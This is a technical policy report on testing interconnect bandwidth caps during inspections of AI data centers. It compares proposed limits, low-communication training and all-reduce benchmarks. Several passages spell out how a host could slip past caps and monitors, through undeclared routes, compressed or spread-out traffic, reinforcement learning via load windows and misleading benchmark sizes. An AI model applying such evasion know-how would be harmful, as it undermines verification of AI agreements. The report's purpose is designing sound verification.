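# Testing interconnect speed during inspections of AI data centers

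## Bandwidth caps and the case for testing them

An interconnect bandwidth cap limits how fast a group of AI chips can exchange data with anything outside the group. Researchers have proposed including such caps in possible future agreements on AI, chiefly between governments that do not trust each other. A data center under a cap could still serve existing models to users, but it could not help train a large new one at any useful speed. Each party to such an agreement will want evidence that the other side's caps are actually in place. Inspectors could gather some by visiting the data center, sending data from one machine to another, and timing the transfer.

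The alternative to such checks may be shutting data centers down. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise in the field, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean doing so, and that better verification tools would let the data centers turn back on.

### Chips, pods and what travels between them

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications at once. Most AI chips in data centers are graphics processors, or GPUs. A node is a server that holds several chips, often eight. The interconnect is the cables and switches that connect the chips within a node and the nodes to one another. A pod is a group of chips, usually spread over several nodes, with fast links between them. Under a bandwidth cap, a pod has only slow links to everything outside it.

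Data center chips differ from gaming chips mainly in having faster links. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early paper on verifying rules about AI training, gives link speeds of 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for Nvidia's H100 and 64 GB/s for the RTX 4090, a consumer card. Network engineers usually measure speed in bits, with eight bits to a byte, so a link of 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) moves 50 GB/s.

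Training needs this speed because developers split the work across many pods. A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, the model makes predictions about a batch of text, and the software then computes a gradient for each parameter, which shows which direction to change it to reduce the error and how strongly the change would affect the error. To train faster, developers put a copy of the model on each pod and give each copy different text. At each step the pods average their gradients, an operation called an all-reduce, so that all the copies make the same change and stay identical.

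Each pod has to send and receive one gradient for every parameter at each training step, which happens every few seconds. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so at 16 bits per gradient, that comes to about 810 gigabytes in each direction per step.

Serving a model, which engineers call inference, by contrast moves little data in or out. The user's text and the model's answer both travel as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 17 bits can identify any token in Llama's vocabulary of 128,000. Two copies of the model answering different users don't need to exchange any data. The chips that jointly hold one copy exchange a lot, and they must span more than one server, because a model of this size does not fit at 16-bit precision on a server with eight H100s.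 The proposals therefore keep the links inside a pod fast and slow down only the links that leave it.

Developers can also split a single model across pods, with some layers in one pod and the next layers in another. The model's intermediate result for each token then has to cross between pods. For Llama, that result is 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each, compared with 17 bits for the token itself. The gap between training and serving is narrower here than with gradients, but still wide.

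Small experiments support the arithmetic. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a project that Scher supervised, measured traffic between two nodes connected by ordinary Ethernet, each with two older GPUs. Training averaged about 1 GB/s between the nodes, while serving averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, some 100,000 times less. Image generation produced the heaviest serving traffic, with bursts of about 700 kilobytes per second. Video generation produced less, and both stayed far below training. A production cluster may spread one copy of a model over dozens of chips, so the exact ratio should not be given much weight. The rough size of the gap is more reliable because it follows from how much data each kind of work has to send.

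Some training may escape a bandwidth cap even if tests confirm that the interconnect stays within it. A cap does not limit training that fits inside one pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also point to reinforcement learning, in which most of the computation goes to generating text and only a little to conventional training, and they leave open whether a cap would prevent it. In low-communication training, pods work alone for hundreds of steps before they synchronize, so anyone choosing a cap has to set it low enough to account for such methods.

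### From the fixed set to the physical switch

The idea of capping bandwidth began with export controls. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its rules on selling advanced chips abroad. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS also asked the public whether a technical measure could keep controlled chips from working together in the large numbers that big training runs need. If so, BIS might exempt chips with that measure from the controls. Its example was a product with up to 256 AI chips that could not communicate with the outside faster than 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Each device might identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a key held in a tamperproof part of the chip.

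Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, took up the question in a 2024 paper whose subtitle repeats the government's wording. They called the idea a "fixed set", meaning a small number of chips that are tightly networked with one another and can't easily be networked with other chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit this paper with introducing the mechanism, though the BIS example already contains most of it. In *FLI Response to BIS*, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's answer, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) suggested a looser approach in which chips could require remote approval to run once they detect that they belong to a cluster above a certain size or link speed.

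A fixed set would be hard to use in an agreement made soon, because manufacturers have to build the restriction into the chips, and a great many existing chips lack it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart proposed putting the restriction in the network instead of the chip. Their version works with chips already in use, but it requires letting inspectors into the data center.

The main component is the limiter, a piece of networking equipment on the pod's outside connection with a physical switch. In the slow position, it passes about 1 megabit per second, which is 8,000 times slower than the 1 gigabyte per second in the BIS example. The fast position allows about 400 gigabits per second, 400,000 times as much as the slow one. A pod would hold 128 chips, the size of the groups in which Meta did most of Llama's pre-training and enough to serve a big model efficiently. The limiter is meant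 to make a large training run perhaps a hundred times slower than on the same chips with ordinary links. Scher and Thiergart present all of these figures as illustrations, and a real agreement would need to work out its own.

The fast position exists because a pod has to load a model before serving it. Loading Llama would take about 75 days at 1 Mb/s but, in principle, around sixteen seconds at 400 Gb/s. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest allowing a pod to use the fast position periodically, for instance once every 48 hours. Even a fully compliant data center would then lift its caps regularly, so an inspector who measured 400 Gb/s would first have to check whether the pod was in a permitted window.

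Because the cap sits in the network, it is easy to remove. Scher and Thiergart count this as a merit, since governments could raise the limits if large training runs became safe, and as a weakness, since a country that changed its mind could break the agreement very quickly. They mention the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The cap also needs continued checking, because someone can move a switch in a data center on any day, whereas much of the checking for chips that leave the factory as a fixed set can happen at the factory.

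No law or treaty in force in early December 2026 appears to impose such a cap. BIS raised its question in a request for comments, not a rule. US law comes closest in its conditions for exporting Nvidia's H200 chips to China and Macau. According to a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, these include proof that American customers have enough supply, a ceiling on the total computing power exported, and assurances about who will use the chips. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, which is advice to the government, names fixed sets and bandwidth bottlenecks among the mechanisms that US export policy could adopt.

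### Four ways to check a cap

Suppose two governments agreed on a cap. The host is the party that owns the data center, and the inspector is the party that checks it. The inspector can use four kinds of check, which are easy to confuse because each can end in a statement such as "this pod is limited to 1 Mb/s".

In a physical inspection, the inspector looks at which devices and cables are present, which way the switch points, and whether anyone has tampered with an enclosure, and has to infer the network speed from the hardware. Scher and Thiergart rely mostly on physical inspection, with random visits, security cameras, and control over the cable supply to keep out cables that are too fast. They also suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case someone hides a transmitter inside. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods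 for international AI agreements*, mention a "networking limit" as something a treaty might contain. Their list of what inspectors would examine on site includes chip identifiers, activity logs, total computing power and signs of tampering, but no measurement of network speed.

Passive monitoring means counting the traffic that the host's own work produces. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, a small program on every node reports how many bytes and packets the node has sent and received. A database collects a reading every 15 seconds, and an alarm goes off if traffic stays above a threshold. The readings show how much data moved but not how much could have moved, because a fast link with little traffic produces the same low count as a slow link. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also call the prototype "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the host's machines, under the host's control.

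Network taps go further and record what the traffic contains. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices, vetted by both sides, that intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with what the host has declared. A tap might log the tokens entering and leaving a server, and a separate cluster could then rerun some of the work to check whether the answers match. The inspector thus learns what the chips were doing, which is more than a test of link speed would reveal. These devices are at the prototype stage.

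In an active test, the inspector generates traffic by having machines in two pods run a benchmark program that exchanges a known amount of data, then times the exchange. An all-reduce benchmark is the natural choice because it reproduces the communication pattern used in training. The result is the speed the route between those machines can deliver at that moment. By repeating the test on other pairs, the inspector can also map which machines can reach each other. These tests do not reveal what the host uses its chips for.

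The published proposals depend on the first three. Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification: security features on the chip, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. A speed test is not one of the six. There appears to be no published protocol for bandwidth tests run by inspectors, and no field trial of one.

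### What an active test might add

The case for active tests therefore starts with the ways a cap can fail, some of which involve no bad intent. A technician might move the switch to its fast position to load a model and forget to move it back. Someone might replace a broken cable with an ordinary Ethernet cable, which typically carries at least 1 Gb/s, a thousand times the cap. If the limiter takes its limit from a software setting, an update could reset that setting. Or the limiter could break and let all traffic through while the switch still points to "slow".

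Visitors and cameras could catch the forgotten switch, and perhaps the wrong cable. They would miss the altered setting and the broken limiter, because the equipment would look normal in both cases. Traffic counters could miss all four while the host only served models, because the counts would stay low. A speed test through the affected connection would show the problem within minutes.

Deliberate evasion is harder to detect. A host that wanted to train in secret could leave the limiter working and send traffic around it by a second route, such as an undeclared cable or an uncapped management network. A speed test finds this route only if the test traffic takes it. Benchmark software uses the network connections that the machine's configuration makes available, and the host normally writes that configuration.

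An unused fast link would matter very little if the inspector had trustworthy counters running continuously on every link, because any attempt to train over it would show up in the counts. Speed tests are worth more where the counters run on equipment that the host controls, or where inspectors come only a few times a year and have no data from between visits. In those conditions, a link that now carries only text is a real concern if it is fast enough to carry gradients later.

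A test can also give stronger evidence that a cap has failed than that it works. If a benchmark moves data between two pods at 400 Gb/s outside any permitted window, the cap on that route is not working, and the host can offer few other explanations. A result of 1 Mb/s may mean that the cap works, but it may also mean that the network was busy, that the inspector set up the benchmark badly, or that the host temporarily slowed the link.

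A slow result also covers only the machines tested and only the time of the test, while a large data center may have hundreds of pods and run all year. Before the result can count as evidence that the host is keeping to the agreement, the inspector has to establish that the tested machines represent the untested ones and that the network behaves the same way at other times.

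## What speed between pods would count as a breach

A measured speed is a breach only if it exceeds a limit set in the agreement. Published proposals for a pod's limit range from 1 megabit per second to 1 gigabit per second, and a draft treaty uses 25 gigabits per second for a related purpose. A workable limit must be above the speed a pod needs for serving models and far below the speed it needs for training them. The proposals differ because they assume different chips and different kinds of serving, and because some rely on the limit alone while others add further obstacles to training.

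### How Scher and Thiergart arrive at 1 Mb/s

Scher and Thiergart work through the example of Llama 3.1 405B, with one copy of the model on each pod of 128 H100 chips. In one training step the pod processes 16 passages of 8,192 tokens, or 131,072 tokens in all. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter, and they credit each chip with 400 trillion useful operations per second. The time for one step is therefore

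(6 × 131,072 × 405 billion) ÷ (128 × 400 trillion) ≈ 6.2 seconds.

Moving the step's 810 GB of gradients in that time requires 131 GB/s in each direction. Scher and Thiergart check the step time by using it to estimate how long Llama's full training run took. They get 70 days, while the reported figure is about 60.

The estimate for serving starts from Meta's measurement that 16 chips can read about 5,000 tokens of users' text per second. Scaled up to 128 chips, at 17 bits per token, this is 85 KB/s coming into the pod. The chips write answers more slowly, so only about 17 KB/s goes out. Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving.

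A cap almost anywhere in that gap would cripple ordinary training, but a host that wanted to cheat would use low-communication training. The best-known method is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. When pods synchronize, they average the changes each has made to its copy of the model, and they can compress those changes before sending them. Scher and Thiergart assume that pods synchronize 100 times less often, send 100 times less data each time, and keep computing during the transfer. A pod then moves 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. To slow even this kind of training about a hundredfold, Scher and Thiergart suggest a cap of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) in each direction. Serving would still have about 50% more bandwidth than it needs.

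The evidence for the two factors of 100 was limited in 2024. DiLoCo had matched ordinary training with 500 steps between synchronizations, but on a model of only 150 million parameters. A later test with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than ordinary training with 125 steps between synchronizations, and even worse with 500. The compression figure came from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Scher and Thiergart multiplied the two savings and describe the result as rough.

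Rearranging their calculation shows what the cap depends on. The speed a pod needs, in bytes per second, is

2F ÷ (6 × T × H × C),

where F is the number of useful operations the pod performs per second, T is the number of tokens it processes per step, H is the number of steps between synchronizations, and C is how many times compression shrinks the data. The 2 is the number of bytes in an uncompressed gradient. The number of parameters cancels out, because a model twice as large has twice as many gradients to send but also takes twice as long over each step. The inspector therefore does not have to guess what size of model the host might train, as long as one pod can hold it. (This is true of models like Llama that use every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them, need more bandwidth for the same amount of computation.)

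By this formula, a pod could train at full speed under a 1 Mb/s cap only if H times C came to about a million. With hundredfold compression, it would synchronize about every 10,000 steps, or once every 18 hours, which is only about ninety times during all of Llama's training. The host could either leave its chips waiting for each transfer and train a hundred times more slowly, or keep them busy and let the copies drift apart for far longer than the 500 steps in the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite. How much worse this drift would make the model is an open question.

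A host could also split one model across pods by layers. Scher and Thiergart imagine 128 pods that each hold a slice of one enormous model and pass 5,000 numbers per token to the next pod. At 1 Mb/s, the pods would process 12.5 tokens per second. Hundredfold compression would raise that to 1,250, still only about 1/2,000 of the rate in Llama's training.

### Why other proposals allow more

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a default limit of 1–10 Mb/s between nodes, and would let a host negotiate a higher one if it can show that its serving requires it. Scher supervised the project, so the proposal is not independent of Scher and Thiergart's, but it uses newer data. For DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume that current hardware serves up to about 10,000 tokens per second per chip. At two bytes per token, a group of 72 chips then needs 1.4 MB/s, or about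 11 Mb/s. That is slightly above the top of their range and eleven times the cap that Scher and Thiergart suggest. The Llama measurements imply only about 300 tokens per second per chip, so a limit well above what Llama needed on H100s could still throttle a busy modern pod.

The highest cap comes from *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief by Lucid Computing, which is developing such a system. Its pod is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips serving a model of about 6 trillion parameters. Lucid calculates that the rack can read at most 450,000 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, with a threefold allowance for encryption and formatting, text needs 5–6 MB/s. Users who send many images could push this to 30–60 MB/s. Lucid roughly doubles the top figure to set a cap of 125 MB/s, or 1 Gb/s. The cap applies to the average over 60 seconds, so a short burst above it would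 not be a breach.

Faster chips, a bulkier text format and images explain nearly all of the thousandfold difference from Scher and Thiergart. The first two together account for a factor of about 64, and images for another factor of 11. Lucid also leaves slightly more headroom.

The figure of 25 Gb/s appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting the development of superhuman AI. The treaty would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips belong to one networked cluster if they share a site, if they work together over a network, or if "the sum of bandwidth between distinct hosts/chassis" is greater than 25 Gb/s. The figure therefore helps determine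 which chips an authority must monitor, but it is not a speed limit. Machines in the same building count as a cluster even if the links between them are slower.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains the choice of 25 Gb/s, which is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. MIRI has since added a memory limit of 1,280 GB to the definition, because a developer could still train a model over the internet on many small, unregistered groups of chips.

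The table compares the figures by applying the formula above to a pod of 128 H100s. The last column gives the number of steps between synchronizations that would let the pod train at full speed with hundredfold compression.

| Figure | Source | What it applies to | Steps between synchronizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s | Scher and Thiergart | Each direction, pod of 128 H100s | About 10,000 |
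| 10 Mb/s | Sarbakysh and Moskvin, top of range | Traffic between nodes | About 1,000 |
| 1 Gb/s | Lucid Computing | Each direction, rack of 72 GB200s, averaged over 60 seconds | About 10 |
| 25 Gb/s | Scher and colleagues | Which chips count as one cluster | 1 |

Ten steps is well within the range that developers have shown to work. Lucid's rack is faster than the H100 pod, and using Lucid's estimate of the rack's speed raises the number of steps to about 60, which is still modest. A cap of 1 Gb/s would therefore do little by itself to stop low-communication training of a model that fits in one pod. The arithmetic does not support the brief's claim that the cap and the routing system would still prevent such training from using several pods efficiently. Random routing is a weak obstacle here because every pod needs the same averaged update.

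Serving and training both need more bandwidth as chips get faster, so a cap set in proportion to a pod's computing power would probably remain suitable for longer than a fixed cap.

### A trial on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested their threshold on their two-node cluster, which had four A100 chips in total and a 100 Gb/s link between the nodes. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model in the ordinary way, traffic between the nodes averaged 2–3 GB/s for each. The software divided each model's parameters between the nodes, so the nodes exchanged parameters as well as gradients at every step.

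The serving tests used one model to answer text questions, another to generate an image every two seconds, and a third to generate five-second videos. Traffic stayed under the threshold of 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s) even for images, which came in bursts of about 700 KB/s, but loading a model at the start exceeded it. Video bursts were further apart because each video takes so much computation. The margin for images is thin, since the tests used only four chips and a pod of 128 could generate many more images. Scher and Thiergart anticipated this problem and suggest that most pods handle only text, with extra oversight for the few that do not.

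Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried to evade their own alarm by training Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, synchronizing every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 GB. The traffic, previously steady, now came in bursts of 150–200 MB/s with long gaps between them. The alarm still went off, because each burst was at least 150 times the threshold.

This DiLoCo run was easy to catch because the nodes neither compressed their updates nor spread them out over time. At 2 GB/s, the ordinary run's 10 terabytes would take about 80 minutes to send. If the DiLoCo run had sent its 100 GB evenly over the same period, it would have averaged 20 MB/s, still twenty times the threshold. Hundredfold compression would have cut that to 0.2 MB/s, which is below both the threshold and a second alarm that Sarbakysh and Moskvin set at 2 GB per hour. They did not test this combination. It would be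 harder to stay below these limits on a full-size pod, because more and faster chips finish their steps sooner and so have more data to send in the same time.

The trial is weak evidence about what a determined government could get past a cap. It was small, and its readings were easy to falsify. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test the experimental runs that take up much of a developer's computing time, or non-AI uses such as weather simulation. They also chose their thresholds partly by looking at graphs of the results.

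### Has low-communication training caught up?

Several results from 2026 bear on whether 1–10 Mb/s is still low enough. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's version of DiLoCo in which groups of chips no longer wait for one another. With eight groups, it matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. The post announcing the method, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports a simulation in which training across eight data centers needed 0.84 Gb/s instead of 198 Gb/s. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over 2–5 Gb/s connections.

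These are large savings, but 0.84 Gb/s is still 840 times the cap that Scher and Thiergart suggest. Google's main aim was to keep training going when chips fail, not to get under such a cap. It synchronized each part of the model every 24 steps, which is frequent for DiLoCo.

Compression has advanced further. Google's researchers found that rounding each value in an update to 4 bits instead of 16 barely raised the model's error, while rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32% and rounding to 1 bit by 83%. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) found that 1 bit per value was enough for a language model of 70 million parameters, but that run covered only early training. A tiny network that Reddy trained to completion needed 5 bits. Google's result is the better guide to a full training run that uses simple rounding.

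More elaborate methods do much better than rounding. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites Covenant-72B, a 72.7-billion-parameter model whose developers compressed updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. Their software tracks what compression leaves out and adds it to the next update. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart based one of their two factors of 100 on fine-tuning experiments. The full training of a fairly large model now supports that factor too. Other researchers are trying to reduce the time chips spend waiting. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, for example, keeps chips busier on slow networks, in tests with models of up to about a billion parameters.

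Rahman also built a simulator to estimate the cost of secretly training a model on many small groups of chips connected by the internet. Each group has at most the computing power of 16 H100s, and the training run uses 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about a quarter of what Llama 3.1 405B took. The hardware costs $12.9 million if each group has a 1 Gb/s connection, $30.7 million at 100 Mb/s, and $119 million at 30 Mb/s. At 10 Mb/s it costs $2.8 billion, because the developer then needs over 3,000 groups.

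A pod of 128 H100s has eight times the computing power of one of these groups, so by the formula above it needs about eight times the bandwidth. The jump in cost would then come between 80 and 240 Mb/s per pod, well above the 1–10 Mb/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose. This comparison is loose because Rahman's simulator extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and because a pod's larger memory would change the best way to organize the training.

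Rahman nevertheless lists bandwidth caps among the least promising countermeasures, because no government could slow every suspicious connection between hidden groups of chips on ordinary broadband. A limiter on a declared pod does not face that problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* reports a broader warning from Ramiah and colleagues, who call the usefulness of networking restrictions "increasingly questionable" because developers can now train with a hundred times less bandwidth. That saving is a serious objection to a cap of gigabits per second, but it matters much less at 1 Mb/s, which is about a millionth of what ordinary training of Llama needs.

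On present evidence, a cap of 1–10 Mb/s would still greatly hinder training across pods of this size. The main uncertainty is how long copies of a large model can train separately before averaging them stops working. If experiments showed that copies could train separately for thousands of steps without harm, the parties would have to lower the cap, but they could not lower it far before it interfered with serving.

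### What Lucid relies on besides the cap

Because its cap is loose, Lucid adds two more obstacles, memory and routing. Each pod would have only enough memory to serve the largest models now in use. Training takes several times as much memory as serving, so a host that tried to train a model ten times larger, with 60 trillion parameters, would have to split each copy over at least 16 pods. Those pods would have to pass intermediate results to one another for every token.

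The routing system would make this exchange slow, because pods could not contact each other directly and a router would send each incoming request to a random pod. If one pod in sixteen held the next part of the model, a message would need sixteen attempts on average to reach a pod that could use it.

Lucid estimates the slowdown as

When the cap on speed between pods is the bottleneck, it slows the workload by a factor of (tokens per second without the cap × crossings between pods per token × bytes per crossing) ÷ (share of pods that can use the message × cap).

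With 12,000 tokens per second, 30 crossings, 8 KB per crossing after fourfold compression, a share of one sixteenth and a cap of 125 MB/s, the slowdown is about 370-fold. Lucid states it as at least 350-fold, which means the host would need at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long, as it would without the restrictions.

Random routing accounts for a factor of 16 in this estimate. If the host could place all the pods with the same part of the model behind one router, every message would reach a useful pod, and Lucid estimates that the slowdown could be as low as a factor of 25. Lucid proposes that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. A speed test would not check whether the routing is random, so it could confirm that a pod's connection carries no more than 1 Gb/s even if the random routing had failed.

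The estimate may also be more than twice as high as it should be. Lucid puts the rack at 720 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. Rahman lists the same rack at 162 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, which implies about 324 quadrillion at 8 bits. Lucid's figure appears to be Nvidia's rating for calculations in which the chip can skip half the values because they are zero, which ordinary training does not allow. The slowdown is proportional to the rack's unrestricted speed, so using Rahman's figure would reduce the estimate from 370 to about 165.

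Lucid calls its number a conservative lower bound, and the analysis does give the host several advantages, such as perfect overlap between computing and communicating. But an AI research tool generated the analysis, and Lucid, which published it, is developing the product. Lucid acknowledges that nobody has yet built the system or tried to defeat it, and plans a prototype for that purpose. Until a prototype produces results, the 350 figure is best read as an illustration of how the obstacles multiply.

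### What an intact cap leaves possible

The United States has already set one speed limit that was obeyed but did not prevent training. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of powerful chips with links of 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with its chip-to-chip links cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 2,048 H800s. Its December 2024 technical report describes how its engineers reorganized the work to reduce traffic between servers and to keep the chips computing while the remaining data moved.

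The H800 complied with the rule, but the rule was far too loose to stop a training run. Its 400 GB/s link was about three million times faster than 1 Mb/s, and the rule did not slow the network between servers at all. In October 2023 the government stopped using link speed as a criterion and controlled chips by their computing power instead, which brought the H800 under the restrictions. Nvidia then offered the H20, which IFP, a think tank in Washington, describes as a downgraded chip designed to comply with the export thresholds. IFP also argues that the power of a single chip has limited strategic relevance where buyers can network chips into clusters. Pod caps address this problem by restricting the network.

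Even under a much stricter cap, a host could do a good deal of training inside one pod. At the speed Scher and Thiergart assume, a pod of 128 H100s would take about seven and a half months to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level above which MIRI's draft treaty prohibits training altogether. The draft's limit for further training of existing models is 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which the pod would reach in a little over three weeks. The host could break both rules without sending anything through the limiter. But it could not match the largest models this way, because a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would occupy the pod for more than 23 years.

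Smaller pods would narrow this gap but make serving less efficient. Lucid openly accepts the gap. Its design concerns only models larger than those the pods can serve, and it leaves checking for training within a pod to a later system that would rerun samples of the host's work.

Reinforcement learning is harder to assess. During this training, a model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and a training step adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is the same work as serving, so a host could use hundreds of pods to generate them and send them out as text at speeds well within the cap, while a single pod ran the training steps.

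The pods that write the attempts would need the updated parameters from time to time. The capped connection is far too slow for that, but the host could send them whenever a pod is allowed to load a model over its fast connection. If that happened every 48 hours, as in Scher and Thiergart's example, the pods would work with parameters up to two days old. It is unclear how much this delay would harm the training, but it would do far less harm than a hundredfold slowdown. Scher and Thiergart warn that a cap may do little if producing text comes to take up most of the computation in training.

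Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest closing this route by having the host first load a model onto a server that the inspector trusts. The inspector would confirm that the model is permitted before it goes on to the pod. A speed test cannot distinguish an approved model from a newly trained one, because both cross the link at the same speed.

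## What an all-reduce benchmark measures

Engineers who run AI data centers already use software to check how fast their chips exchange data, and an inspector could use the same programs. On Nvidia hardware, the Nvidia Collective Communications Library (NCCL) moves data between chips during training. Nvidia publishes nccl-tests, a set of small programs that each make the library repeat one kind of exchange and time it. The documentation, *NCCL tests*, covers all-reduce and several other kinds of exchange. AMD and Amazon offer similar tools for their own chips.

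The all-reduce program gives each participating chip a list of numbers, called the payload. The chips add their lists together, position by position, until each chip has all the totals. The numbers are filler rather than gradients, and the program only checks the totals and records how long the exchange took.

### An all-reduce with four pods

The simplest method would be for every pod to send its list to one collector, which adds the lists and sends back the totals. But the collector's connection would then carry everyone's data, and each additional pod would slow the process further. A ring spreads the load evenly. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia's library runs a ring, and the example here follows that description with invented numbers.

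Four pods, A to D, each hold four numbers. Each pod sends only to the next one, and D sends to A. In the first step, A sends its first number to B, B its second to C, C its third to D, and D its fourth to A, all at the same time. Each pod adds the number it receives to its own number in that position. In the second and third steps, each pod passes on the sum it just made. Bold marks the numbers that changed in each step.

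| Pod | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, **4004** | 1, 2, **3303**, 4004 | 1, **2222**, 3303, 4004 |
| B | 10, 20, 30, 40 | **11**, 20, 30, 40 | 11, 20, 30, **4044** | 11, 20, **3333**, 4044 |
| C | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 100, **220**, 300, 400 | **111**, 220, 300, 400 | 111, 220, 300, **4444** |
| D | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 | 1000, 2000, **3300**, 4000 | 1000, **2220**, 3300, 4000 | **1111**, 2220, 3300, 4000 |

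After three steps each pod holds one finished total. In three more steps the pods pass these totals around the ring, each keeping a copy of every total it receives. Each pod then holds all four totals, 1111, 2222, 3333 and 4444. In a real all-reduce each number would be a block of perhaps millions of gradients, but the steps are the same.

Each pod has sent six numbers to combine lists of four, or 1.5 times the payload. With n pods, the library cuts the list into n pieces. Adding takes n − 1 steps and copying takes another n − 1, and each pod sends one piece per step. The total that each pod sends is therefore

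2(n − 1) ÷ n × payload.

This comes to 1.75 times the payload for eight pods and approaches twice the payload for very large groups.

### Algorithm bandwidth and bus bandwidth

The benchmark prints two speeds. Algorithm bandwidth is the payload divided by the time. Bus bandwidth is the algorithm bandwidth multiplied by 2(n − 1)/n, where n is the number of participants, and it estimates how much data each participant sent per second. A reply in *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, explains that the program measures only the algorithm bandwidth. The program calculates bus bandwidth so that engineers can compare it with the speed of the hardware links.

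Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for AI Network Fabrics*, give an example in which eight chips complete an all-reduce of 1 GB in 10 milliseconds. The algorithm bandwidth is 100 GB/s and the bus bandwidth is 175 GB/s. With two participants the multiplier is 1, so the two figures agree. In a sample run that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes for its own chips, both are 40.69 GB/s. (That run moved 33,554,432 bytes in 768 microseconds, which is 43.69 GB/s by the usual definition. The printed figure is right only if a gigabyte means 2<sup>30</sup> bytes, so an inspector should also record the units.)

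Bus bandwidth is the natural figure to compare with a cap on the traffic leaving a pod, but it can overstate that traffic because the program calculates it from the number of chips, not pods. Suppose two pods of eight chips each run an all-reduce together, and the chips in each pod first combine their numbers over the fast internal links. Each pod then has to send the payload only once. The program still multiplies by 1.875, the factor for sixteen participants, which overstates the traffic through the limiter by almost a factor of two.

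This may explain a discrepancy in a test log from D-Robotics (2026), a Chinese robotics company. An all-reduce across sixteen chips had a bus bandwidth of 354.6 GB/s, while four network cards tested directly delivered a total of 184.6 GB/s. If the chips were in two nodes of eight and each node combined its numbers first, only about 189 GB/s had to cross the network, which is close to what the four cards delivered. Alternatively, the all-reduce may have used more than those four cards.

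An inspector can avoid the problem by running the benchmark with one chip from each pod, so that the number of participants equals the number of pods. A setting in nccl-tests divides the chips into such groups, each with one chip per node, and runs all the groups in parallel. The program prints the speed of only one group. If eight groups share one limiter, each may appear to run at an eighth of the cap, and the inspector has to add up the groups' speeds.

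### Startup delay and message size

Every transfer takes a short time to start, however little data it carries. A simple model of the time for one transfer is

time = startup delay + size ÷ bandwidth.

A ring all-reduce consists of 2(n − 1) such transfers in a row, each carrying 1/n of the payload, so

time = 2(n − 1) × (startup delay + payload ÷ (n × bandwidth)).

Hu and colleagues put the delay at about 1 microsecond per transfer for the method NCCL normally uses for small messages, and about 6 microseconds for the method it uses for large ones. They considered a full timing formula of this kind but abandoned it because too many other factors affect the result, such as how the chips are spread over nodes. The model is still good enough to show which term dominates.

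With eight pods, 400 Gb/s links and a 1 KB payload, the fourteen transfers spend about 14 microseconds starting up and less than a tenth of a microsecond moving data at full speed. The benchmark would show a bus bandwidth of about 125 MB/s, or 1 Gb/s, so an uncapped network would appear to comply with the 1 Gb/s cap that Lucid proposes. With a 1 GB payload, startup takes about 84 microseconds out of 35 milliseconds, and the result is very close to the true speed.

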